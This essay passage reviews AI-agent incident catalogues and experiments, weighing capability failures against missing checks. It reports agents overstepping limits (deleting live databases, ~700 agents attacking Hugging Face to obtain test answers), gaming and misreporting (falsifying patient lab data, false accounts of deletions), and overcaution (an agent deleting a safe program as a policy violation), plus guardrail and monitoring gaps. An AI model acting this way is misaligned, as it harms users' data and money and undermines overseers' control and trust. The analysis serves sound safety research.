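The observers' records of landings show how much difference such data can make. Pilots are supposed to abandon an approach as unstable if the aircraft's speed, height or settings are outside certain limits. On ordinary flights, 97% of unstable approaches ended in a safe landing, although in 10% the crew exceeded some limit, for example by touching down slightly late. Crews abandoned the other 3%, and in 98% of those cases they exceeded some limit while climbing away, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. An automatic rule that forced crews to abandon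 every unstable approach would prevent some landing accidents but would make a difficult manoeuvre more than thirty times as common. A study of landing accidents alone might find that many crews had continued unstable approaches, which would make the rule look like an obvious remedy, but it could not show whether the rule would save lives on balance.

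## What catalogues of AI incidents show

Catalogues of AI incidents also lack the totals needed to calculate failure rates, but they cover failures that transport and factory regulators do not record, such as miscalculated benefits and deleted databases. Researchers compile most of these catalogues from news stories, company statements and users' complaints. In the broadest catalogue, the most common cause of incidents is a system doing its task badly. Catalogues of incidents involving AI agents contain many more cases in which a system took a harmful step and nothing stopped it, although the step was often also a mistake.

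### Systems that do not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that much harm comes from AI that simply fails at its task. They found that earlier researchers had acknowledged this problem but had done little to examine it systematically. They also argued that the label "AI" invites claims that products cannot meet. They cited the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who compared such products to snake oil, and a finding that many "intelligent" systems in public agencies were simple models built on hand-written rules. They also cited a study in which policymakers often defined AI by how human-like it was, which could distract them from more ordinary defects. The paper covers products that predate today's agents, so it provides little evidence about what current models can do.

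Later evidence from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of reports of harm, gives the argument some support. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identifies six ways in which AI leads to harm, based on incidents in the database. Three involve intent: someone designs a system to do harm, misuses a harmless one, or attacks one. The other three are unintentional: the system fails, its human supervisors fail, or a system that works as intended does harm because it does not suit its setting.

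Hoffmann then looked for these mechanisms in 200 randomly chosen incidents, allowing more than one per incident. AI failure, which covers errors, malfunctions and biased output, contributed to 89 incidents, more than any other mechanism. Given the sample size, the share in the whole database could plausibly lie between about 38% and 51%. Hoffmann concludes that organisations keep using AI for tasks it cannot yet do reliably. In Arkansas, for example, a program that allocated hours of home care to disabled people mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of recipients. Neither the state agency nor the supplier noticed until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

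Some incidents that Hoffmann describes as failures of oversight were also failures of capability. A testing organisation used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take an English test required for a British visa. The software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. The organisation declared a result invalid only if two staff members agreed, which they did for more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled thousands of visas. Hoffmann attributes the reviewers' decisions partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. But accurate software would not have flagged nearly everyone, and a manager who looked at the overall rate could have stopped the process, so the case passes both counterfactual tests.

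When a system is used in an unsuitable setting, oversight can prevent harm that greater capability would not. Starbucks used a program that assigned shifts based on how busy it expected each shop to be. Staff received constantly changing schedules at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. Even a program that predicted customer numbers perfectly might have produced schedules like these. A rule requiring two weeks' notice of any change would have protected the staff without improving the predictions.

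Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capabilities. "Capabilities" here means breadth and power, often estimated from the computing power used to train the model, and not how reliably a system does its particular task. Hoffmann bases this conclusion on examples of harm from simple, single-purpose systems rather than on a calculated correlation. The conclusion is a reason to regulate weak systems as well as powerful ones, but it doesn't conflict with the finding that unreliable systems cause much of the harm.

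### Agents that nobody attacked

The catalogue that Wang and colleagues published in November 2026 covers only AI agents. It includes 199 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, of which 72 caused real harm outside tests and demonstrations. In 62 of those 72, there was no attacker, and the agents were doing ordinary work such as fixing software or sorting email. The most common harm was data loss, which occurred in 32 incidents.

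| Root cause | Incidents with real harm | What the agent did |
|---|---:|---|
| Wrong target | 23 | Acted on the wrong environment, file path, recipient or amount |
| Unchecked authority | 21 | Took a high-impact step that a human process would have limited or required someone to confirm |
| Goal overreach | 10 | Left the scope of its task |
| Disregarded instruction | 7 | Broke an explicit rule from its user |
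| Other causes | 11 | Various, including two cases of prompt injection |

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Researchers demonstrate this far more often than it causes known harm. The catalogue includes 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, and 76 of them were prompt injection. Largely because of these demonstrations, following untrusted instructions is the most common cause across all 199 incidents, with 82, but it caused only two of the 72 incidents with real harm.

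The share of incidents without an attacker also depends on what the compilers left out. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events disclosed from 2022 to September 2026. It classes 92 as safety failures without an adversary, 87 of which caused real harm. Real attacks caused harm in another 92 records, so safety failures make up 47% of the 184 harmful records. Among cases in which a generative AI system itself acted, the share is 42% (34 of 81), against 86% in the catalogue of Wang and colleagues. One likely reason for the gap is that Wang and colleagues excluded incidents in which an agent's owner was malicious. Both catalogues still contain many harmful accidents without an attacker.

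Wang and colleagues also count an event only if an agent took an action through a tool. They would exclude a case where an agent failed to restart a crashed server or ignored an alarm, however much damage followed. Their catalogue therefore cannot show how common failure to act is among AI agents, although Leveson and Thomas list it first among their four kinds of unsafe control.

### Why "wrong target" passes both tests

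The Replit deletion of July 2025 shows how hard it can be to choose a single root cause. The customer, SaaStr, had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent's development work shared a database with the live website, and its commands deleted the live data. The agent then gave a false account of what it had done. One could classify the root cause as a disregarded instruction, because the agent broke the freeze on changes; a wrong target, because it altered live data; or unchecked authority, because it held credentials for the live database.

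A competent engineer with the same credentials would have respected the freeze, so the incident meets the test for a capability failure. It also meets the test for an oversight failure, because the same agent could not have deleted the live data if the company had given it a separate database and withheld the live credentials.

A deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 gave the same results. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the agent encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a database volume to fix the problem. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, though the company recovered its data two days later. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent listed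 the safety rules it had broken, including one against destructive actions without permission.

That rule was an instruction the agent could ignore, so it was not a check. A competent engineer would have asked before deleting anything. A hosting service that required a person to confirm before deleting the volume would have stopped even this agent. Crane blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards. The agent's "confession" suggests that it ignored a rule, but is weak evidence of why, since agents often misreport their own actions.

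The label "wrong target" does not show whether a check, a more capable agent, or either one would have prevented the loss. If an agent loses data from a live database that nothing identified as live, a careful engineer might have made the same mistake, and only a check would have helped. If an agent pays £200 to the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names, a spending limit would let the payment through. Only a more accurate agent would have avoided the loss, unless the company can afford to have a person review every small payment.

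Wang and colleagues attribute each incident to the cause closest to the agent's decision. This rule probably favours mistakes over missing checks, because the company had usually decided on credentials and approvals long before the agent acted. The table below shows how much the totals could change if wrong targets, overreach and disregarded instructions count as limited capability and progressively more of the incidents are assumed to pass both tests.

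| How to count the 72 harmful incidents | Limited capability | Unchecked action |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each label counts as one cause | 40 (56%) | 21 (29%) |
| Wrong targets count as both | 40 (56%) | 44 (61%) |
| Overreach and disregarded instructions also count as both | 40 (56%) | 61 (85%) |
| Unchecked authority also counts as both | 61 (85%) | 61 (85%) |

If each incident had only one cause, the labels would suggest that capability matters about twice as much as missing checks. Counting just the wrong-target incidents under both causes reverses the order. Nobody has applied the two tests to all 72 incidents, so the true figures are unknown, but there are reasons to expect a large overlap. Companies can often keep live credentials away from an agent or require approval for a destructive command, as Wang and colleagues recommend. Many incidents labelled "unchecked authority" also involved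 poor decisions. In one, coding agents published internal screenshots under employees' accounts, which a competent employee would have known not to do.

### The model, its guardrails and its user

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this difficulty by allowing several causes per report. It studies damage to computer files, using 290 public reports about coding agents from February 2024 to March 2026. It looks for causes in the model, in the user's review of the model's actions, and in the harness, the software that carries out the model's commands and contains its guardrails.

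| Where the cause lay | Reports | Share of 290 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harness | 218 | 75% |
| Model | 168 | 58% |
| User's review | 105 | 36% |

The shares add up to 169%. Because 218 and 168 make 386, at least 96 of the 290 reports (33%) must have involved both the harness and the model, and the true number could be much higher.

The model pursued the wrong goal in 76 reports, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 50, it went beyond the task. Some small errors had large effects. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. In 28 reports, the user's instruction had dropped out of the text available to the model during a long session. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone could not fix this.

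Guardrails often existed but did not cover what the agent did. In 77 reports, the harness restricted the agent's built-in tools but not ordinary system commands that had the same effect. In 52, a filter checked a command's wording but not its effect on the files. Guardrails that were too strict also led to harm. One user switched off deletion protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Classifying such an accident as a missing check is correct but incomplete, because the user had a check and found it unworkable.

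There are two reasons for caution about the harness's high share. First, only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm, while 49 describe a demonstrated attack and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated effect. People can report a gap in a guardrail before anything goes wrong, but they usually notice a model's mistake only after it has done damage, so the harness may be a less common cause among the harmful cases. Second, Zhong and colleagues built a file system to close such gaps, which may have influenced the causes they looked for.

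In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used the same kind of complaint but focused on the models. They confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 issues that users had filed on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. The three most common types were breaking a constraint, carrying out a destructive operation (134 cases) and bypassing an access control (100). They rated 326 failures, or 60%, as high or critical in severity. More than 65% occurred while an agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software.

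Al Hasan and Biswas left out six software frameworks because users of those frameworks complained mostly about the tools and not about the underlying models. Zhong and colleagues counted faults in the tools as causes. This difference in which complaints each team accepted partly explains why the first study may suggest that models are the main problem, while the second may suggest that guardrails are.

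Many of the 547 failures again involve both a poor decision and a missing limit. One developer asked an agent to set up a small database on Microsoft's cloud service. The agent chose an enterprise version at $375 a month without checking the size of the data or the price. The developer discovered this six months later, when a $2,400 bill arrived for a database that should have cost about $30. A competent engineer would have checked the price, and a spending cap would have stopped the charges early.

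The study also found 12 cases in which an agent wrongly treated a safe request as forbidden. In one, the agent mistook a program that blocked offensive usernames for a policy violation and deleted it against the user's wishes. Training a model to avoid harm can therefore cause harm too, though such cases made up only about 2% of the failures.

### Agents that went beyond their task

Some agents cause harm by doing more than their users want, even though they are capable of doing what was asked. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. METR found some deception as well as overreach in 25 cases, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so METR judges that routine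 monitoring could have caught all 44. However, reviewing logs after an incident would not undo damage such as the deletion of a file.

Such cases pass the capability test, since a competent employee would have stayed within the task. But while a model that followed its instructions more faithfully would have done less harm, one that was better at solving difficult problems might have done more.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the clearest example. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in environments that it had meant to isolate from the outside world. Some agents had tasks they could not complete and looked for a way to cheat. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) summarises METR's investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents exchanged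 more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, though nobody had told them to. They were trying to get the test solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached internal datasets and credentials.

A less skilled model could not have done this. An honest worker would have reported that the task was impossible, so the agents lacked restraint rather than technical ability. The incident passes the oversight test if OpenAI could have isolated the agents effectively or stopped them once they began to coordinate. Six days would have been long enough for someone to intervene if they were watching and recognised what was happening. The isolation was itself a check, and it failed, so OpenAI could not have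 learned which checks to trust just from a finding that "checks matter".

Early accounts also understated the number of attacking agents, putting it at one or two before METR found roughly 700. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on 26 August, but some matters remained undisclosed, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

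### Which incidents people report

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the edited episodes of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. The show needed a complete re-edit, and TV4 postponed it until 2027. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) relayed a claim that an AI agent had deleted the episodes. On the same day, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) described the agent's role as disputed and cited the newspaper Aftonbladet's report that hundreds of days of work had been lost. Two days later, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reported that TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup. TV4 still denied that an agent was responsible when *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) appeared on 19 October.

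A working backup would have prevented most of the loss, so the incident passes the oversight test, but TV4's own investigation found that a person took the unchecked action. A catalogue based on the first headlines would have listed the loss as caused by AI agents.

Such reversals seem to be rare, but smaller mistakes are common. Wang and colleagues compared 253 reports with the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. Two reports, including the one on the Swedish case, conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. Mallett's article on PocketOS contains a similar small mistake. It describes Anthropic as the operator of Cursor, but Anthropic only supplied the model.

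A more serious problem is that dramatic incidents attract more attention. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists 12 reports about the Hugging Face attack, five about Replit and three about PocketOS, but only one about an agent that allegedly deleted 15 years of a family's photographs. Many similar losses may never have been reported. Ordinary capability failures are even less likely to appear, because a programmer who gets useless code from an agent usually just rewrites it. The catalogues may therefore understate how often weak systems waste time or money and, to a lesser extent, how often they cause disasters.

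Successful controls are also missing from the catalogues because, as Kumar and colleagues note, people seldom report them. For 390 of their 487 records, the sources give no information about how any control performed. The researchers' employer sells security products for AI agents, a conflict of interest they acknowledge.

Disclosure also depends heavily on a few companies and researchers. Of METR's 44 cases, 21 come from reports that Anthropic published about its own models, and 18 come from METR's own tests. Only two came from companies that shared them anonymously. A company that publishes its failures will look worse than one that does not. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. It has urged companies to log such incidents systematically and preferably to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

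These biases can make autonomy look more dangerous than the evidence warrants. Among generative systems that acted by themselves, Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 54% of records about fully autonomous systems, against 8% each for assistants and systems that needed approval. But the records on assistants and approval-gated systems are mostly vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed before anyone was harmed. When Kumar and colleagues used their full catalogue and gave each group the same mix of disclosures, the shares became 45% for fully autonomous systems, 42% for assistants and 41% for systems that needed approval. The raw gap is therefore poor evidence that approval helps, although very few records involve both approval and real use, so the adjusted figures are not evidence that approval makes no difference.

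### Who decides the cause

AI models now do much of the work of finding, sorting and labelling incidents, often including incidents that similar models caused.

| Catalogue | Records | Main sources | Who assigned the labels |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 200 | Random sample of a database based on journalism | Hoffmann |
| Wang and colleagues | 199 | Web searches by AI agents | Two models, with a third to settle disagreements |
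| Zhong and colleagues | 290 | GitHub, social media and forums | The researchers for the first 100, then an agent for all 290, with human review |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 547 | GitHub issues, filtered by three models | Three people |
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 | Security advisories, company disclosures, news and other sources | One person, with a second to check the labels |
| METR | 44 | METR's tests and company reports | A Claude model graded severity |

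Models make it practical to compile large catalogues, but they can introduce errors that are hard to detect. Al Hasan and Biswas's three models passed only 789 of the 16,586 issues to human reviewers, who rejected 242 of them. The reviewers could therefore correct false alarms, but they would not have seen any real failure among the other 15,797 issues. In METR's catalogue, a model made by Anthropic graded many incidents that involved other Anthropic models. A grader from another company would have been a useful comparison, although the overlap does not prove bias.

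Wang and colleagues tested their labels by asking a model to classify the 72 harmful incidents again without seeing the earlier results. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The new labels matched the old ones on the root cause in 55 of 72 incidents (76%). This gives a kappa of 0.70, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The labels matched on whether there was an attacker in 66 incidents (92%), but the kappa was slightly lower, at 0.68, because most incidents had no attacker and two labellers would often agree about that even if they were guessing.

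The model that repeated the labelling had also settled disagreements the first time, so the test probably overstates how well independent labellers would agree. Even so, the repeat gave 17 incidents a different root cause. The catalogue attributes 23 incidents to wrong target and 21 to unchecked authority, a difference too small to establish which is more common. Labelling disagreements have much less effect on the finding that most of the harmful incidents in the catalogue had no attacker.

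### More incidents and more use

The number of incidents Wang and colleagues accepted rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Most of the increase came from incidents without an attacker, which rose from 13 to 77, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. The monthly rate of incidents without an attacker rose about sevenfold.

The rise may partly reflect wider use, as with the French industrial accidents, but the catalogue does not record how much work agents did. Journalists may also have become more interested in such stories, and companies may have given agents access to more important systems, where the same mistake would cause a reportable loss. The rise is good evidence that the total harm from agents doing ordinary work has grown, but it doesn't show whether the agents, the checks on them or the amount of work they do changed most.

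## What controlled experiments on AI agents show

Experiments can separate causes that are mixed together in catalogues of failures, because the experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. Researchers studying AI agents have varied the hazard in the agent's surroundings, the model that makes the decisions, and the checks on the agent's actions. Most of these experiments date from 2026, and nearly all use simulated workplaces.

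### Adding and removing the hazard

Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents in their catalogue as 108 offline replications. Each contains the hazard that the original report blamed, and 106 of them also have a control version, which keeps the task but lacks the hazard. The hazard's effect, τ, is the harm rate with the hazard minus the harm rate without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, for example, did harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard and in 1 of 549 runs without it, so

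τ = 64/357 − 1/549 = 17.9% − 0.2% = 17.7 percentage points

Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. A few of the controls were imperfect, but the hazard rather than the task caused nearly all the harm.

In the replication of the Replit deletion, a user reports a broken search function during a freeze on changes. The project's notes for programmers state that the tests use the same database as the live site, and the tests begin by recreating one of its tables. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair therefore wipes 1,206 live records. The models did this in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs, where the tests used a temporary database. Running the tests is normally good practice, but the shared database made it harmful. A program inspected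 the database after each run, so the result did not depend on the agent's own account.

Results differed widely between hazards, which the average does not show. All five models did harm in 18 of the 108 replications, none did in 51, and some but not all did in the other 39.

Wang and colleagues also replicated the first step of the Hugging Face attack, in which agents began to coordinate on a message board. They gave 35 of 70 agents a task they could not finish because another agent had the key they needed. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 posted requests for their key. When the same line listed a read-only copy of some files instead, no agent posted. In another run, a rule forbade agents to message each other, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That run's instructions also mentioned scoring, which may have added pressure, so the two posting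 rates are not comparable. Leaving the board out of the configuration file kept agents off it, but the rule did not.

An AI agent may take a forbidden action because it has lost the rule against it. When a long task fills the space a model has for text, the software around it summarises the earlier text, and the summary may keep the goal but drop the restrictions. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Missing Boundary*, using simulated office and computing jobs. They varied whether the agent was under pressure, whether its notes still included the limits on its authority, and whether the software offered a forbidden action. When the limits were missing and the forbidden action was available, agents took it in up to 55% of runs. In ten further kinds of work the rate was 62%, and it fell to zero when the researchers restored the limits but left the forbidden action available.

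The researchers also found no harm when the software offered no forbidden action, but this was true by definition because they counted only forbidden actions as harm. The result about missing limits is more informative. It is not clear that the agents lacked capability, because an employee with the same incomplete notes might have done the same. But the forbidden actions included destroying data and committing money, and a careful employee might have asked before doing either.

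Pressure alone made little difference in that experiment, perhaps because there was always a permitted way to finish the job. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) covers tasks that an agent cannot finish without breaking a documented rule. Software that kept pushing the agent to continue raised violations from 38.9% to 68.8% of runs across three models that anyone can download, and from zero to 27.1% in a commercial model. If the results of *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) apply to these agents, they had usually not overlooked the rule. In that test of 12 models under similar pressure, almost all violations came after the agent had read the rule, and in most of the runs examined the agent had also written it down.

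### Changing the model

In the replications, differences between incidents explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, and differences between models explained only 2%. It would be easy to conclude that the choice of model hardly matters, but a rough calculation shows why that is wrong. For an outcome that either happens or does not,

share explained by models ≈ variance of the models' harm rates / [p × (1 − p)]

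where p is the average harm rate. The five models' rates were 18%, 19%, 25%, 31% and 33%, which gives about 0.0037 / 0.19, or 2%. Yet the worst model did nearly twice as much harm as the best, so a company that switched from one to the other would prevent almost half of the harm. Even if a sixth model had never done any harm, the share explained by models would rise only to about 7%. The 2% figure means that one can predict harm much better from the situation than from the model's name. It does not limit how much a better model could help.

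The five models also date from about the same time. Wang and colleagues later tested a newer one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of the replications. It did harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five on the same 63. The newer model's 95% confidence interval is 9% to 18%, so it may be no better than the best of the others. The comparison leaves out 30 replications because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies and 15 because of a setup error. Copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also built the replications, which could have raised or lowered its rate of harm.

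Older and weaker models did harm in 23 of the 51 replications in which the five current models had done none, which is evidence of progress over a longer period. One of these replications reproduces a cryptocurrency transfer worth $441,000 that an agent made after confusing two units. Better models seem to have eliminated some mistakes of this kind, but the total reduction in harm is unknown because the weaker models ran only on replications that the current models had passed.

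### Whether stronger models exceed their limits less often

A model that is better at its task might also be better at finding a forbidden way to complete it. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured the two abilities separately by giving eight models 30 security-testing tasks in which the agent must find a hidden code. In one task, the code is in a helpdesk ticket that the agent's account cannot open, but an internal function lets the agent assign the ticket to itself. In one version of each task, the agent may use any method; in the other, the client forbids the only one that works, so an honest agent has to give up.

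| Model | Found the code when any method was allowed | Stayed within the client's limits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 34% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 68% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 55% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44% | 61% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12% | 87% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12% | 76% |

The results from the eight models are only weak evidence that stronger models overreach more. Skill and staying within limits have a correlation of about −0.7 across all eight, but without the two weakest models it is about −0.2, which is close to nothing for six models. Caldwell and colleagues point out that a weak model can look safe because it never gets near the limits. The strongest model was also twice as likely as the second strongest to stay within its limits, so high skill does not have to come with overreach.

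The scores for staying within limits are probably somewhat too low. Another model reviewed the runs in which the agent had not submitted the code, and an expert who checked 50 of the violations that model reported found 14 false alarms. The tasks also overstate how often agents would overreach in ordinary work, where there is usually a permitted way to finish.

Performance targets can have a similar effect to dead ends. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 jobs in which a performance target conflicted with a rule. In one job, the agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 in the database qualified. One model changed the laboratory results of 25 other patients and described the changes as corrections. The share of runs with deliberate violations ranged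 from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

Li and colleagues also compared nine models with their predecessors. Violations rose in four product families and fell in five. Only two changes were too large to attribute to chance, and both were increases, from 40% to 63% in Grok and from 6% to 21% in GPT. This is good evidence that a newer version can be worse, but nine pairs are too few to show that newer versions usually are.

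Ignorance of the rules explains little of this misconduct. When the models later judged their own runs, seven of the eleven that had broken rules called at least 82% of those runs unethical. These seven could recognise a violation but did not act on it while pursuing the target. A competent employee would have reported the shortfall in patients, so these cases pass the capability test, but greater technical skill would not necessarily prevent them.

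### Scattered and consistent failures

An agent with a wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, while an agent that loses its way on a long task should fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving a model the same question at least 30 times and dividing its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

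Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. If bias² is 0.06 and variance is 0.02, the error-incoherence is 25%, so most of the error is consistent.

The longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. It also held when Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question, so question difficulty cannot fully explain it. In one family of models, larger versions made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller versions on easy questions, but at least as inconsistent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents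 than like the pursuit of a hidden goal. They caution that their tasks had clear right answers, and that consistent errors could dominate if developers train a model towards the wrong objective.

The harmful steps in the replications were mostly consistent. Wang and colleagues had the models redo 208 of them with nothing changed and classed only 14 as rare slips. The two findings are compatible, since a typical replication lasted only 3 to 12 turns, which left little time for errors to accumulate. The replications also show that a consistent failure need not be purposeful, since an agent that never notices the shared database will unintentionally wipe it every time.

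Averaging several attempts reduces scatter, but it does not correct a mistake that every attempt makes. Hägele and colleagues found that variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts. But if five copies of a model all misclassify the tests as harmless, a vote among them would still favor running the tests. Averaging also cannot help once the first attempt has deleted the data.

### Adding warnings and checks

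Wang and colleagues tested several ways of telling agents about a hazard. For each model, they used the 7 to 11 replications in which it did harm most reliably, so the starting harm rates are very high.

| Change to the replication | Harm rates of the five models |
|---|---|
| No change | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note after each tool's output | 83% to 98% |
| User's message repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
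| Note that states the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 1 run in 40 for the best model, at most 62% for the others |
| Safe method available but not mentioned | 67% to 100% |
| Task mentions the safe method | 17% to 60% |

In the Replit replication, the most effective note said that the tests would delete the live database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 1 of 40 runs when the notes stated this consequence and in 58% of runs when they left it out, apparently because it failed to work out what the facts implied. Repeating the rule helped much less here than restoring lost limits did in the experiment by Ying and colleagues. A likely reason is that the agents in that experiment could easily recognise the forbidden action once they knew the rule, whereas an agent running tests may not realise that it is changing live data.

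These notes are instructions, not checks, and they help only if someone has already identified the hazard. A company that knew its tests would wipe the live database could simply run them on a separate one.

Wang and colleagues also tried defences proposed in the incident reports or by the vendors. The table shows the results summed across all five models.

| Defence | Runs with harm |
|---|---:|
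| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) |
| Limits on tools, such as restricted credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 |

The rows cover different replications, so they give only a rough ranking of the defences. They still suggest that limits enforced by software work better than instructions, as one would expect if many agents fail to recognise the danger. The zeros are uncertain because each model had only 27 runs with confirmation, and a model with a true harm rate of 12% could plausibly do no harm in that many runs.

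GPT-5.6-luna finished a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than without any defence (94 of 234). Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent kept waiting after it asked for confirmation, or that the user refused a step the task needed. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, and the other four models finished a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without. The simulated user approved only what the task called for and never got tired or careless, so the result is an estimate of what confirmation could achieve at its best. Real users may do much worse.

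A user may be able to reduce an agent's violations without approving each step. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, violations under pressure fell back to the no-pressure level when the user asked the agent questions, but stayed near the higher level with three kinds of quiet user.

The software that runs a model can affect how often it exceeds its task as much as the model itself does. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents 500 harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went beyond its task in 27.7% of runs in Anthropic's Claude Code, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, a program that stops to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks on average, 75% against 70%, so stopping to ask does not seem to have made it less useful. But the programs also differ in their tools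 and instructions, and Qu and colleagues left out OpenHands runs that timed out, so stopping to ask may not explain the whole gap in how often the model went beyond its task.

### A file system that holds changes for review

Asking the user to approve every action interrupts the agent, and the user may not be able to tell from a command what it will do. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, lets the agent act first. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, but the original files stay the same until the user accepts the changes. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files that the command created, altered or deleted, and it can return to an earlier state.

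Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which an ordinary command had a hidden destructive effect. For instance, a program meant to tidy the layout of code also deleted documents. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, the same model noticed and reversed the damage in 8 projects, but accepted it as part of the job in the other three. In one of these, a script copied a project's source code to a new location and then deleted the original. The user could still have rejected the changes in all three, but the experiment did not test whether real users would.

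On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed the user's attention 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. A check that allows reversal can therefore require less of the user's attention than one that requires permission in advance. However, it cannot undo some actions, such as reading a password or sending an email. YoloFS still requires permission before granting access to sensitive files.

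### Skill, information or a check

In the YoloFS experiment, a model that had let the damage happen usually recognised it once it saw a list of changed files, so it may have lacked information rather than skill. Wang and colleagues similarly classed 53 of their 208 harmful runs as cases in which the agent "never saw the hazard".

Wang and colleagues applied that label when a warning, given either early or just before the harmful step, at least halved the harm, so the agent may still have had the facts. A separate review examined 164 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm. In 64 of them, something the agent had read earlier revealed the hazard. The agents did not name the hazard before acting in any of the 164 runs.

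Under the capability test, an agent lacked capability if it read that the tests use the live database and ran them anyway, because a competent programmer with the same information would have done better. The same is true if the agent could have learned this from a file that a careful programmer would read before running them, since knowing when to look is part of the job. If the information was not available anywhere, as when a tool changes secretly after the user has approved it, capability is not the cause and only a check can help.

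Whether a mistake counts as a failure of capability can depend on which models are available. To save space, Apple's iCloud storage may replace files on a computer with empty placeholders. An agent copied such placeholders to a new folder and deleted the originals, which destroyed the files. In a replication, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated this mistake in every run, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoided it. Its success shows that an agent could reasonably have known better, so the mistake counts as a failure of capability. The case also passes the oversight test, because a file system that kept the originals until the user had reviewed the copies would have prevented the loss.

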